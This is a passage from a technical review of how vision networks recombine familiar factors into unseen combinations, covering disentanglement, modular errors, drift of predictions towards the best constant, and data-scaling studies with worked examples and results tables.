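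If a developer needs separation for another reason, such as keeping a protected attribute out of a decision, a little extra information can improve it considerably. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two mixed code numbers to the two factors, which lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often produced a perfect DCI score, even when the correlation was strong.

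### Where separation helps a robot's readout

Separation can make a readout more reliable if the images come from the encoder's training distribution. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. The seven factors were the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations are impossible. The million images in the dataset cover about 0.065% of the roughly 1.5 billion possible states.

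The group trained readouts to predict every factor except colour, using some cube colours for training and others for testing. When the encoder had seen all the colours and only the readout had not, more disentangled codes led to smaller errors. The relationship was strong for readouts made of decision trees, which examine one code number at a time, and mild for small neural networks, which can combine code numbers and so undo some of the mixing.

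Disentanglement made little difference when the colours were also new to the encoder, and its effect was minor at best on 1,809 photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped considerably with both the new colours and the photographs, but had no effect when the encoder had already seen the colours. This fits the earlier evidence that training for invariance can help when a model should ignore the unfamiliar factor, as these readouts did with colour.

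### One network branch per factor

Camposampiero and colleagues built the separation into the network instead of encouraging it with a penalty. An explicitly disentangled network has a complete subnetwork for each factor, so an error in predicting colour changes only the colour subnetwork. On missing pairings (similarity index 1), this design scored on average 21 percentage points higher than ConvNeXt, the strongest of the ordinary architectures. But it needs 300% to 600% more parameters than a single network, depending on the number of factors.

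Their Attribute Invariant Networks are a cheaper version. The prediction for factor i is

f_i(x) = g_i(m(h_i(x))).

For each factor i, a small encoder h_i, which is a single convolutional layer, extracts features from the image. A large network m, shared by all factors, processes each factor's features separately, and a small output layer g_i then gives the answer. Errors for colour change the colour encoder and the shared network, but never the shape encoder. The design adds only 6.4% to 16% to the number of parameters. It saves less computing time than memory, because the shared network must run once for every factor.

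The group compared the three designs at similarity index 1, using ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, as the basis for each and again requiring every factor to be right:

| Dataset | Single network | Attribute Invariant Network | One branch per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| I-RAVEN | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| CLEVR | 25% | 54% | 54% |

On I-RAVEN and CLEVR, separating only the first layer produced most or all of the improvement. On MPI3D, complete branches added another 17 points, so the shared layers were evidently still hurting performance.

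Complete branches still got more than half of the Cars3D images wrong. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independence between the factors. A likely reason is that each branch sees the whole image. If the training set contains no large cubes, size remains a clue to shape, and the shape branch can learn to use size even though it isn't trained on errors in predicting size.

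### Later layers can mix the factors again

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to study why a decoder can fail even when it receives perfectly separated factors. A network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate units, and has to draw a blurred dot there. The training set has no dots in a central square, but every x value and every y value from that square appears in training dots outside it.

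When asked for a dot in the empty region, the networks drew several. Their output resembled a sum of memorised pictures, some with the right x and others with the right y. To see what happened on the way, the group measured how each layer's activity changes with the two positions. Let g_xx be the squared strength of the change with x, g_yy the same for y, and g_xy the overlap between the two changes. The factorisation score is

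1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

The score is 1 if x and y affect the layer in unrelated directions, and 1/2 if they have exactly the same effect. It fell from layer to layer, so the network gradually mixed factors that it had received separately. This mixing could also explain why the decoder of Montero's group failed with perfect inputs, although Liang and colleagues did not test that decoder.

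They found two remedies, both of which lead the network to represent each factor as a separate picture. In one, every value of x and every value of y gets its own picture, the same size as the output, and a penalty favours simple patterns. The network then learns to represent each x position as a vertical stripe and each y position as a horizontal one, and the dot belongs where they cross. Without the penalty, the same design had the lowest error on positions included in training and the highest on positions left out.

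The other remedy changes the training data. For pictures N pixels wide, the group added N vertical and N horizontal stripes, each showing only one of the two positions. A network trained on stripes alone drew crossed stripes for a new pair of positions. With about 7N dots added, it could also draw dots in the missing region. Networks trained only on dots needed roughly N³ growth in the number of images. Doubling the picture's width would thus require about eight times as many images with dots alone, but only twice as many with stripes and dots.

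It is unclear how far either remedy extends beyond dots. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but any picture of a shape also shows its size and position.

### Inverting a structured decoder

An encoder's answer need not be final. A model can also look for the code from which a decoder would redraw the image. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, argue that this approach makes it much easier to build in the right assumptions. They divide the code into slots, groups of numbers that each represent one concept, such as an animal or a background. They then assume that the concepts interact only in limited ways. In the simplest case, the image is a sum with one term per slot:

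f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

A designer can enforce this by giving the decoder a separate network for each term. The rule then holds for every combination of slots, including those missing from training.

There is no comparably simple rule for an encoder. Real images are only a tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements, and the constraint on a correct encoder depends on the shape of that part, including the region with the unseen combinations. Brady and colleagues prove that if the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the code's length, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given image can be almost anything. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, so this applies to codes of up to 23 numbers.

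One study tested encoders on rendered pictures of animals. After training from scratch, every encoder identified nearly all familiar combinations. On new pairings of animal and background, the supervised encoders were almost never completely right, and an unsupervised one was right 8% of the time. Accuracy was between 53% and 65% on new pairings of animal and texture, and between 96% and almost 100% on new pairs of animals that did not overlap. As in the 2022 study by Montero's group, pairings were easy when the concepts affected different pixels.

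The group then used a decoder in two ways. In replay, the decoder draws new combinations of familiar slots, and the encoder trains on these pictures. In search, the encoder produces an initial code, which the model adjusts step by step until the decoder's picture matches the image. Replay clearly improved accuracy on new pairings of animal and background, and search improved it further. Search also helped with textures, where replay was not possible because an animal and its texture share a slot and the model can't swap one without the other. Encoders pretrained on large photograph collections improved too, so a decoder isn't the only way to get better results.

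This success is consistent with the earlier failures of decoders. Brady and colleagues discouraged each pixel from depending on more than one slot, which suits scenes made of an animal and a background. An animal's shape and position belong to the same slot, so the decoder does not have to recombine them across slots. Liang and colleagues' dots don't fit the simple sum either, because a dot's brightness is the product of a function of x and a function of y.

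### Separating objects instead of factors

Object-centric models also use slots, one for each object in a scene. A red cube and a blue ball then have separate codes, but the cube's colour and shape may still be mixed within its slot. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared slot codes with dense ones, which describe a picture patch by patch.

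Their rendered scenes contain three to six objects. In CLEVRTex, one of three collections, an object has a shape, a size and a material, which gives 192 possible kinds. The group reserved 20% of the kinds for the test and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all kinds, always with the same number of images. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then answered questions about each scene from its code. The dense code came from DINOv2, a widely used pretrained image encoder, and the object-centric code from DINOSAURv2, which condenses DINOv2's output from 256 vectors to 7 slots. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about scenes with unseen kinds of object in CLEVRTex:

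| Kinds of object in training | Dense, small readout | Object-centric, small readout | Dense, large readout | Object-centric, large readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Separating the objects clearly helped with the small readout, but the advantage in the hardest setting almost disappeared with the large one. On the other two collections, the object-centric code was at most 1.6 points better with the small readout and at most 0.4 points better with the large one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric codes are better for harder generalisation, but their results support this mainly for small readouts. These codes also needed fewer training images and less computation to reach a given accuracy.

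The group also gave the readout the true properties of every object instead of a code. After training on 80% of the kinds of object, it answered almost every question about new kinds correctly. After training on 20%, it struggled to reach 80% accuracy. This qualifies the near-perfect result of Schott and colleagues. A readout can handle new combinations of true factor values when it only has to report them, but answering questions about them is harder, and the readout must also learn to do that from varied examples.

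The success reported in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* is also limited. As Kapl and colleagues note, those models were shown only one object at a time, and the training set included every combination of properties for all other objects.

### What each remedy requires

Every remedy that improved recombination depends on some extra knowledge or assumption:

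| Remedy | Where it helped | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One branch per factor, or an Attribute Invariant Network | missing pairings in controlled datasets | labels for every factor |
| A picture for each factor value, with a penalty | dots in missing positions | known factor values and simple patterns |
| Training images with a single factor | dots in missing positions | factors that can appear alone |
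| Structured decoder with replay or search | animals with new backgrounds; search also for textures | concepts that interact in limited ways |
| Object-centric code | questions about new kinds of object, mainly with a small readout | scenes that divide into objects |

The studies used different data and measures, so their gains can't be ranked. MPI3D has labels for every factor, but ordinary photographs rarely do. Structured decoders and object-centric codes can be learned without such labels. They separate whole objects and backgrounds, but not an object's shape from its position, and the autoencoders failed on pairings of that kind.

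## When one factor is unfamiliar, do the other predictions stay right?

A model that misjudges the size of an unusually large heart may still report its position correctly, or it may get every property wrong. To tell these cases apart, Schott and colleagues ran a second test in which only one factor in each image had an unfamiliar value, and scored that factor separately from the familiar ones. If only the predictions for the unfamiliar factor get worse, the model's errors are modular.

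### One unfamiliar value per image

An image with factor values y belongs to this test set if there is exactly one factor i for which

yᵢ ≠ y′ᵢ for every training image y′.

For the extrapolation split of MPI3D, the group withheld the last of the six object colours, the last of the three camera heights, the last of the three background colours, and the last four of the 40 settings of each arm joint. The share of images with only familiar values is

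5/6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 9/10 × 9/10 = 30%,

and these images form the training set. Another 43% of the images have exactly one unfamiliar value, and the remaining 27% have two or more. Only the 43% belong to the single-factor test.

The training set leaves out a third of the camera heights and a third of the backgrounds, but only a tenth of each joint's settings. As a result, about 70% of the single-factor images have an unfamiliar height or background, and only 16% have an unfamiliar joint setting.

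The composition split withholds no individual values, so it has no test images in which exactly one factor is unfamiliar. The evidence for modular errors therefore covers interpolation and extrapolation, but not recombination. When Montero's group tested autoencoders on squares in combinations withheld from training, the models often drew the wrong shape in the right place. This hints that errors may be modular in recombination too, but those models reconstructed images rather than predicting factor values.

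### Which predictions stayed accurate

On average, the models predicted the familiar factors almost as well as on the random split. Their scores for the unfamiliar factor fell sharply, except for interpolation on Shapes3D, where they were nearly as high as on the random split.

The scores for familiar factors also varied much more than they did on the random split. An average near the baseline can hide a few bad cases: if nine models score 1 and a tenth scores 0.5, the average is still 0.95. Schott and colleagues therefore say only that the models "can be fairly modular". A developer can't infer from these results that a particular model will still predict the other factors correctly.

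Some factors are more disruptive than others. When the group made one factor unfamiliar at a time and measured the overall score, camera height in MPI3D had a large effect. They point out that changing the camera height also moves the tip of the robot arm in the picture. A network that infers the joint settings from the tip's position may then get those wrong too.

But part of this effect may come from the scoring. Suppose a model predicts all familiar factors perfectly and always gives the nearest training value for the unfamiliar one. If that factor is camera height, the prediction is off by one step on a scale of three, which gives an R² of −0.5. If it is a joint, the prediction is off by one to four steps on a scale of 40, which gives 0.94. The average score over the seven factors is then 0.79 with an unfamiliar height and 0.99 with an unfamiliar joint setting, although the errors are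 perfectly modular in both cases. One would need the score for the joints alone at the unfamiliar height to show that camera height disturbs other predictions.

### Errors within an object

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with whole objects. They trained 200 object-centric models and 50 ordinary variational autoencoders on five datasets of pictures containing several objects. At test time, they gave one object in each picture a random new colour or the texture of the woodcut *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In one dataset, they instead added a triangle, a shape absent from training.

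The object-centric models' predictions hardly changed for the unaltered objects but often became significantly worse for the altered object. The group excluded the colour of a recoloured object and the shape of the triangle from the predictions, so these errors were in the object's other properties, such as its size or position.

This limits how far the finding of Schott's group generalises. The two studies differ in several ways. The object-centric models learned their codes without labels, and the woodcut texture is more like a new disturbance than a new value of a known factor. Retraining the readout on the altered pictures did not help significantly, which suggests that the code had deteriorated. When Dittadi and colleagues cropped the whole picture or covered part of it, predictions worsened about as much as they had for a single altered object.

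### Separate outputs do not need separate parts

In preliminary experiments, Schott and colleagues found no correlation between their measure of modular errors, which uses only a network's outputs, and measures of the network's internal modularity, such as how its neurons cluster. So a network with modular errors may not contain a separate module for each factor.

A small calculation shows how they can come apart. Take the entangled code that stores size s and position p as s + p and s − p. Suppose the encoder overestimates the size by e. Both numbers in the code are now wrong:

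s + e + p and s + e − p.

Suppose a code contains two numbers, s + e + p and s + e − p, where s is the size, p is the position and e is an error. The readout computes the position as half their difference, which is exactly p because the error cancels, and the size as half their sum, which is s + e. The error therefore affects only the size prediction, even though both numbers depend on both factors.

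### What the wrong answer looks like

To describe the errors on the unfamiliar factor, Schott and colleagues used the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |truth − training mean|.

For a joint of the MPI3D arm, training covers settings 0 to 35, with a mean of 17.5. If the true setting is 38, the denominator is 20.5:

| Predicted setting | r |
|---|---|
| 38, the correct answer | 1 |
| 35, the last setting in training | 0.85 |
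| 30 | 0.61 |
| 17.5, the training mean | 0 |
| 5 | 0.61 |

Only a few values of r reached 1 across the supervised and pretrained models. The group concluded that the models predict values closer to the training mean instead of extrapolating.

A ratio below 1 is weak evidence for this on its own. A model that predicts 35 for every setting beyond 35 also has ratios below 1, although its predictions only stop at the edge of its training range. The ratio also ignores direction, so 5 and 30 count as equally good answers.

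The group's correlations are stronger evidence. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the models' predictions of the unfamiliar factors correlated at 0.57 or higher with one another and at −0.48 or lower with the true values. A negative correlation means that predictions tend to fall as the true value rises, as we would expect if the pull towards the mean gets stronger with distance. For true settings of 36, 37, 38 and 39, for example, a model might predict 34, 33, 31 and 30. A model that stopped at the edge of the training range would give the same answer for all four. If the group pooled several factors in one correlation, though, differences between the factors could partly explain why it is negative.

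Networks of the same design started from different random seeds usually made the most similar predictions. The design therefore influences how a network goes wrong, but even very different designs made similar mistakes. On CelebGlow, the dataset of faces, some models' predictions correlated positively with the truth, but even the best of these models was visibly far off.

### Why predictions approach a constant

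Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar drift in a much wider range of tasks. (This is a different group from the one behind *Modality Fault Lines*.) They compared a network's predictions with the best constant answer, which is the answer c that minimises the average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

c* = argmin (1/N) Σ loss(c, yᵢ).

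The best constant prediction depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the mean of the training labels, and the predictions of the models that Schott's group tested moved towards this mean. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each class in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the training mean with an uncertainty large enough to cover the spread of all the labels.

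The group trained networks on eight datasets of Amazon reviews and photographs of everyday objects, animals, furniture, skin lesions and faces. The test data differed from the training data in ways such as added blur, drawings instead of photographs, and patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the group trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier's average confidence is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can separate them perfectly. The higher this confidence, the closer the networks' predictions were to the best constant. This held for all three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text.

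In the networks that also predicted their uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs. This contradicts the simpler explanation that outputs shrink towards zero on such inputs.

Kang and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. A trained layer responds mainly to a few directions in its input, which are the ones that training examples use.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal.
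3. The signal weakens further in later layers.
4. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that a network adds whatever the input is. Training has set these so that, on their own, they produce roughly the best constant answer.

The group checked these steps in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. The signal weakened similarly in a larger ImageNet network, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which keep internal signals at a standard scale. The group also proved, for a simplified type of deep network, that the output for an unfamiliar input is small unless its features lie close to a single direction in each layer.

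For a joint of the MPI3D arm, we can picture the network's output as 17.5 plus a signal. An image with the joint at 38 needs a signal of 20.5. If only 40% of that signal reaches the output, the network predicts 17.5 + 8.2 = 25.7. In this simple picture, r is the fraction of the signal that reaches the output, here 0.4.

The mechanism doesn't yet explain modular errors. If the whole signal weakened, every prediction should drift towards its own average, including predictions of the familiar factors. For errors to stay modular, the signal must weaken only in the features the network uses for the unfamiliar factor. That is plausible for a large heart whose position and orientation are familiar, but neither group tested it.

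The two studies also differ in whether the correct label lies within the training range. Blurring a photograph of a 40-year-old does not change the person's age, so the correct label stays within the range, whereas in extrapolation it lies outside. Kang and colleagues note that their distance measure is informative only if the test sets have similar labels, so their results support the drift in extrapolation only by analogy.

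### Exceptions to the drift

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. One involves adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. On adversarial digits, the signal grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the best constant. The other involves networks that estimate people's ages from photographs. Their predictions approached the constant when the group blurred the faces, but the networks predicted higher ages when the group added impulse noise, which scatters random bright and dark pixels. The group suspects that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise was not unfamiliar in the relevant sense, because it looked like a strong version of a feature they had learned.

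Prediction errors can also grow without limit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to square numbers between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. A network with the ReLU activation function continues in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9 above 3, which gives 27 instead of 36 for x = 6. A network with GELU, an activation function common in transformers, returned about 1,100 for 200 and 1,180 for −200, when the correct answer for both is 40,000.

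This example also shows a weakness of the ratio r, which can be below 1 even when the answer is three times as large as any value in training. The mean of x² over the training range is 3, so the answer 27 has r = (27 − 3)/(36 − 3) = 0.73.

Rocha and colleagues argue that both results are correct in their own setting. Predictions approach a constant when the input has many dimensions and normalisation or a bounded output limits the values. They diverge when a network without normalisation predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that for infinitely wide standard networks, there are always training sets that lead to pathologically large predictions elsewhere, and that a single normalisation layer prevents this. Kang's group saw predictions drift towards a constant even in networks without such a layer, which is consistent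 with the theorem because it shows only that some training sets cause trouble.

Schott et al.'s benchmark probably contains a case of divergence too. On the extrapolation split of MPI3D, always predicting the training mean of each factor would give an average R² of about −0.3, and even always predicting the wrong end of the training range would give about −3.9. The coordinate-based network averaged −4.2, with large differences between seeds, so at least one of its runs must have predicted values well outside the training range.

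### Using the drift to make cautious decisions

If a network's predictions approach a known constant on unfamiliar inputs, a developer can choose the training task so that this constant leads to a safe decision. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a network may classify a picture or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. If the network is right with probability p, answering earns on average

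p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

so it should answer only if p is above 80%.

The group trained one network to predict the reward of each option and had it choose the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −4, so with ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for each class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. For abstaining, it is 0. As pictures become less familiar, the predicted rewards approach these values, and abstaining becomes the option with the highest prediction. An ordinary classifier learns only which class is correct, and abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, so its best constant prediction gives no reason to abstain.

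On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar pictures. On unfamiliar ones, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned clearly more, while the classifier almost never abstained. The group also calculated the reward of an ideal strategy that used the unfamiliar test data to calibrate its confidence, and the reward-predicting network came much closer to this ideal than the classifier did. The group does not present its approach as the best way to decide when to abstain, and the approach can work only where predictions approach the constant.

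The same drift is less helpful when a network predicts a single number, as in the benchmark of Schott's group. A predicted size near the average looks like any other answer, so nothing marks it as unreliable. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than a diverging prediction, because people are less likely to suspect it.

### Several unfamiliar factors at once

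The finding that errors are modular applies to images with one unfamiliar value, but in the MPI3D extrapolation split, more than a quarter of the images have two or more. The single-factor results would carry over to these images if each factor had a separate effect. However, studies that changed several things at once, such as the comparison of 26 algorithms by Jeon's group, found that the effects do not simply add up.

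*LIBERO-Plus* measured this for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera pictures and a written instruction. It completed 97.1% of its tasks under normal conditions, 59.7% after a change of camera viewpoint and 76.7% with noisy pictures. There are two simple ways to predict its success rate with both disturbances:

- Adding the losses gives 97.1 − 37.4 − 20.4 = 39.3%.
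- Multiplying the proportions that remain gives 97.1 × (59.7/97.1) × (76.7/97.1) = 47.2%.

The researchers tested the second prediction. With s₀₀ for the success rate under normal conditions, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for one disturbance and s₁₁ for both, their measure of interaction has the same sign as

s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁.

They ran 2,000 trials for each disturbance and each pair. The measure was consistently negative, meaning that the pairs did more harm than independent effects would have, though not necessarily more than the sum of the separate losses. In the example, a success rate of 43% would be below the product-based prediction but above the sum-based one.

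*LIBERO-Plus* attributes the extra harm to entangled representations. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because losing a backup camera view could also cause the harm. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it completed only 16.8% of the tasks after a change of viewpoint. Noise in the wrist camera's images could remove information the model relies on when the main camera has moved.

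In October 2026, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Invariance*, measured interactions inside a model instead. Their model judges from speech, text and video whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. It divides its internal code into several learned factors, usually six. The group replaced one factor with values from similar clips of another speaker and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then replaced two factors together and calculated

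interaction = joint effect − effect of the first − effect of the second.

The interaction was positive for 53.3% of the pairs and negative for 46.7%, which matches 8 and 7 of the 15 possible pairs of six factors. Its average size was 0.084, compared with the group's usual cut-off of 0.2 for treating a single factor's effect as negligible.

The positive interactions are better evidence than the negative ones that effects do not add up, because the formula uses the size of each change and ignores its direction. Suppose one replacement raises the prediction by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.2, and together they raise it by 0.1. These effects add up exactly, but the formula gives 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.4. If the size of a change is its absolute value, effects that add up can't produce a positive value, because the size of the joint change is never more than the sum of the separate sizes.

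The factors in this study have no names, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that their replacements establish cause and effect, so it is uncertain whether properties such as size and camera height interact in the same way. Scoring each familiar factor on the MPI3D images with two or more unfamiliar values would directly test whether errors stay confined to the unfamiliar factors as more factors become unfamiliar.

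## Do more data and larger pretrained models solve the problem?

A training set can grow by gaining more images of combinations of factors it already contains, or by gaining new combinations. In experiments that separate the two, new combinations help a network recombine factors, while extra images of old ones make little difference. Data from the web usually add both at once, so one can't tell from a large model's good score which of them produced it.

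### More images or more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes each training set by two numbers, n and k. Two factors have n values each, and each value appears in k combinations during training. The training set covers n · k of the n² combinations, and the remaining n · (n − k) form the test set. The earlier grid of three shapes and three colours, with six cells filled and three empty, is the case n = 3, k = 2. Adding more images of the six filled cells, for example with the objects in new positions, changes neither n nor k.

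The group trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on dSprites hearts, Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, rendered animals in various settings, and abstract outlines of their own. Each network predicted both factors. The scores are, if anything, too high, because the group kept the version of each network that did best on the test images.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones, with drops of up to 95 percentage points. In every dataset, accuracy held up fairly well on at least one of the two factors. It fell by only 3 points for the orientation of the outlines and by 17 for object colour in Shapes3D, but by far more for other factors in the same datasets. Accuracy on the coloured digits fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three digits. A network can fall below chance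 if it has learned which pairs never occur in training. If all its red training digits were zeros and threes, it may call a red six a zero or a three, which is always wrong.

To test whether more data helps, the group set n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000, and up to 120,000 on two datasets. With four times the data, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

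This test is extreme because with k = 1, every heart might be red and every red object a heart, so the network can't learn from any number of images which feature the label "heart" refers to. But the group also varied the number of MPI3D photographs with k = 2, where the images do separate the two labels, and adding more again brought no improvement.

Training on more combinations of digit and colour greatly improved accuracy on new combinations. With 60,000 coloured digits in both cases, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on new combinations when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours, and 95.1% when it appeared in eight.

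Accuracy on the withheld combinations also rose when the group increased the number of values, n, and withheld one combination per value. Better coverage may explain part of this gain, since the training set then includes two thirds of the grid at n = 3 but nine tenths at n = 10. But accuracy also rose with n when k stayed the same, even though the training set then covers a shrinking share of the grid. One possible explanation is that storing every combination separately becomes harder as values are added, which favours learning the factors themselves.

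Similarly, in language, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that transformers handle new sentence structures better when their training data contain more ways of building a phrase. This variety can be increased without enlarging the dataset.

### What changes inside the network

The networks' internal codes changed along with their scores. Uselis and colleagues measured how close the codes were to a linearly factored representation, in which the code of an image is a sum of one vector per factor value:

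code(red heart) = vector(red) + vector(heart).

They expressed the fit as an R² score. The group also trained a separate linear readout on all combinations, including those the network had never seen, to find out whether the code contained the two factors at all. The results fall into three phases, according to the share of combinations in the training set:

| Combinations in training | Readout trained on all combinations | Form of the codes | Accuracy on new combinations |
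|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | below 80% | entangled | at chance |
| about 10% to 75% | reaches 100% | sums begin to fit | 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries between the phases are rough, as the group gives both 10% and 25% as the start of the middle phase. The phases also describe separate networks trained on different training sets, not stages in the training of one network.

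In the middle phase, the code contains both factors, but the network's own readout still gets many new combinations wrong. The readout was trained only on familiar combinations, so its boundary between red and blue may be in the wrong place for a shape that never appeared in red.

A developer would need data covering more than three quarters of all combinations to reach the last phase, and web data cover far fewer. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, most noun-adjective pairings never occur in the captions. "Melted apple", for example, is rare or missing.

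### Why codes that add up allow recombination

Suppose the codes are exact sums and the training set is the grid with n = 3 and k = 2. Number the shapes ellipse, heart, square and the colours red, green, blue. The blue ellipse, pair (1, 3), is missing from training, but its code follows from three that are present:

code(1, 3) = code(1, 2) − code(2, 2) + code(2, 3)

In words, this is green ellipse − green heart + blue heart, the same cancellation that Mahajan and colleagues applied to the logarithms of image probabilities. With made-up vectors of two numbers each, let ellipse be (1, 1), heart (3, 0), green (0, 2) and blue (2, 5). The three training codes are then (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 5), and

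(1, 3) − (3, 2) + (5, 5) = (3, 6),

which is indeed ellipse plus blue.

A linear readout benefits because its score for "blue" is also a sum of one part from the shape and one from the colour. If the part from the shape is the same for every shape, a readout that recognises blue hearts also recognises blue ellipses.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear readout that is right about every unseen combination. For n = 10, that means 20 combinations out of 100. The theorem has several assumptions:

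- The codes are exact sums for all combinations, including the unseen ones.
- The 2n vectors for the factor values span 2n − 1 dimensions. This leaves enough room for a readout to ignore shape while it reads colour. Without it, two different combinations could even have the same code.
- Every training combination has equally many images, and the other factors vary evenly within each.
- The training combinations form a chain, as in the grid above, where each shape shares a colour with the next.

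The chain is easy to overlook because a training set can lack it even when each value appears in two combinations. With four shapes and four colours, for example, a training set could pair the first two shapes only with the first two colours, and the last two shapes only with the last two colours. No sum of training codes would then give the first shape in the last colour.

The published proof also mistakenly treats all 2n equations as independent. In the example, red ellipse + green heart + blue square has the same total as green ellipse + blue heart + red square, so any one of the six codes can be calculated from the other five. The conclusion still holds because the remaining equations determine every missing code.

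The theorem requires far fewer combinations than the experiments did because it assumes an encoder whose codes are already additive. Learning such an encoder from scratch took more than three quarters of the combinations in the grid.

### Must the codes of a successful model add up?

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They assumed that a model recombines factors successfully and worked out what its codes must look like. Success, by their definition, has three parts:

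- Divisibility: for every combination, at least one possible code leads the readout to that answer.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set is right about all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for the same image.

They prove that the codes must then be linearly factored, and that directions belonging to different factors must be orthogonal. For example, the step from red to blue must be at right angles to the step from heart to square. The proof covers factors with two values each, a fixed encoder, and a linear readout trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. For m factors, the permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the grid, or sets of m + 1 combinations made up of a starting point and others that each differ from it in a single factor.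 With three factors, these sets contain five and four of the eight combinations, respectively. Conversely, codes with this structure are enough for success under the same conditions.

The right angles matter because training tends to place the boundary between two values where the margin on both sides is widest. If the colour direction were not at right angles to the shape direction, the position of that boundary would depend on which shapes the training set included, and so would the readout's predictions.

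This condition is weaker than disentanglement because each factor needs its own direction in the code, but not its own number. The entangled code from earlier, which stores size s and position p as s + p and s − p, fully meets the condition because it is the sum of (s, s) and (p, −p), which are at right angles. Disentanglement scores measure whether each factor has its own number, which may be one reason they were an unreliable guide to recombination.

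The claim that this structure is necessary depends heavily on stability. A readout that always gives the right answer but is more confident after training on one dataset than on another violates stability, so the proof does not cover it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also acknowledge that the theory keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the readout, whereas in practice an encoder learns once from a single dataset. A model could therefore recombine well without having exactly this structure.

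### How far pretrained encoders have this structure

The group looked for the structure in three families of pretrained encoders. CLIP learned from captioned web images to give each image a code close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. SigLIP learned similarly but with a different loss, and DINO learned from images without captions. On dSprites, MPI3D and rendered animals, sums of one vector per factor value only partly fitted the codes, with an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

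Orthogonality was closer to the ideal. The average similarity between directions of different factors was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights.

Encoders whose codes were closer to sums also did better on new combinations. The group trained linear readouts on 10% of all combinations and tested them on another 10%, and the relationship held on all three datasets. But the models also differ in size and training data, so this correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the success. The test is also fairly easy, because when the training combinations come from all over the grid, most test combinations differ from at least one of them in only one factor.

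The 2025 study tested pretrained encoders more severely by varying how many combinations the readout could learn from. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of small neural-network readouts on new combinations of factors in the abstract outlines:

| Encoder | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| CLIP, large | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |
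| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| DINO, large | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |

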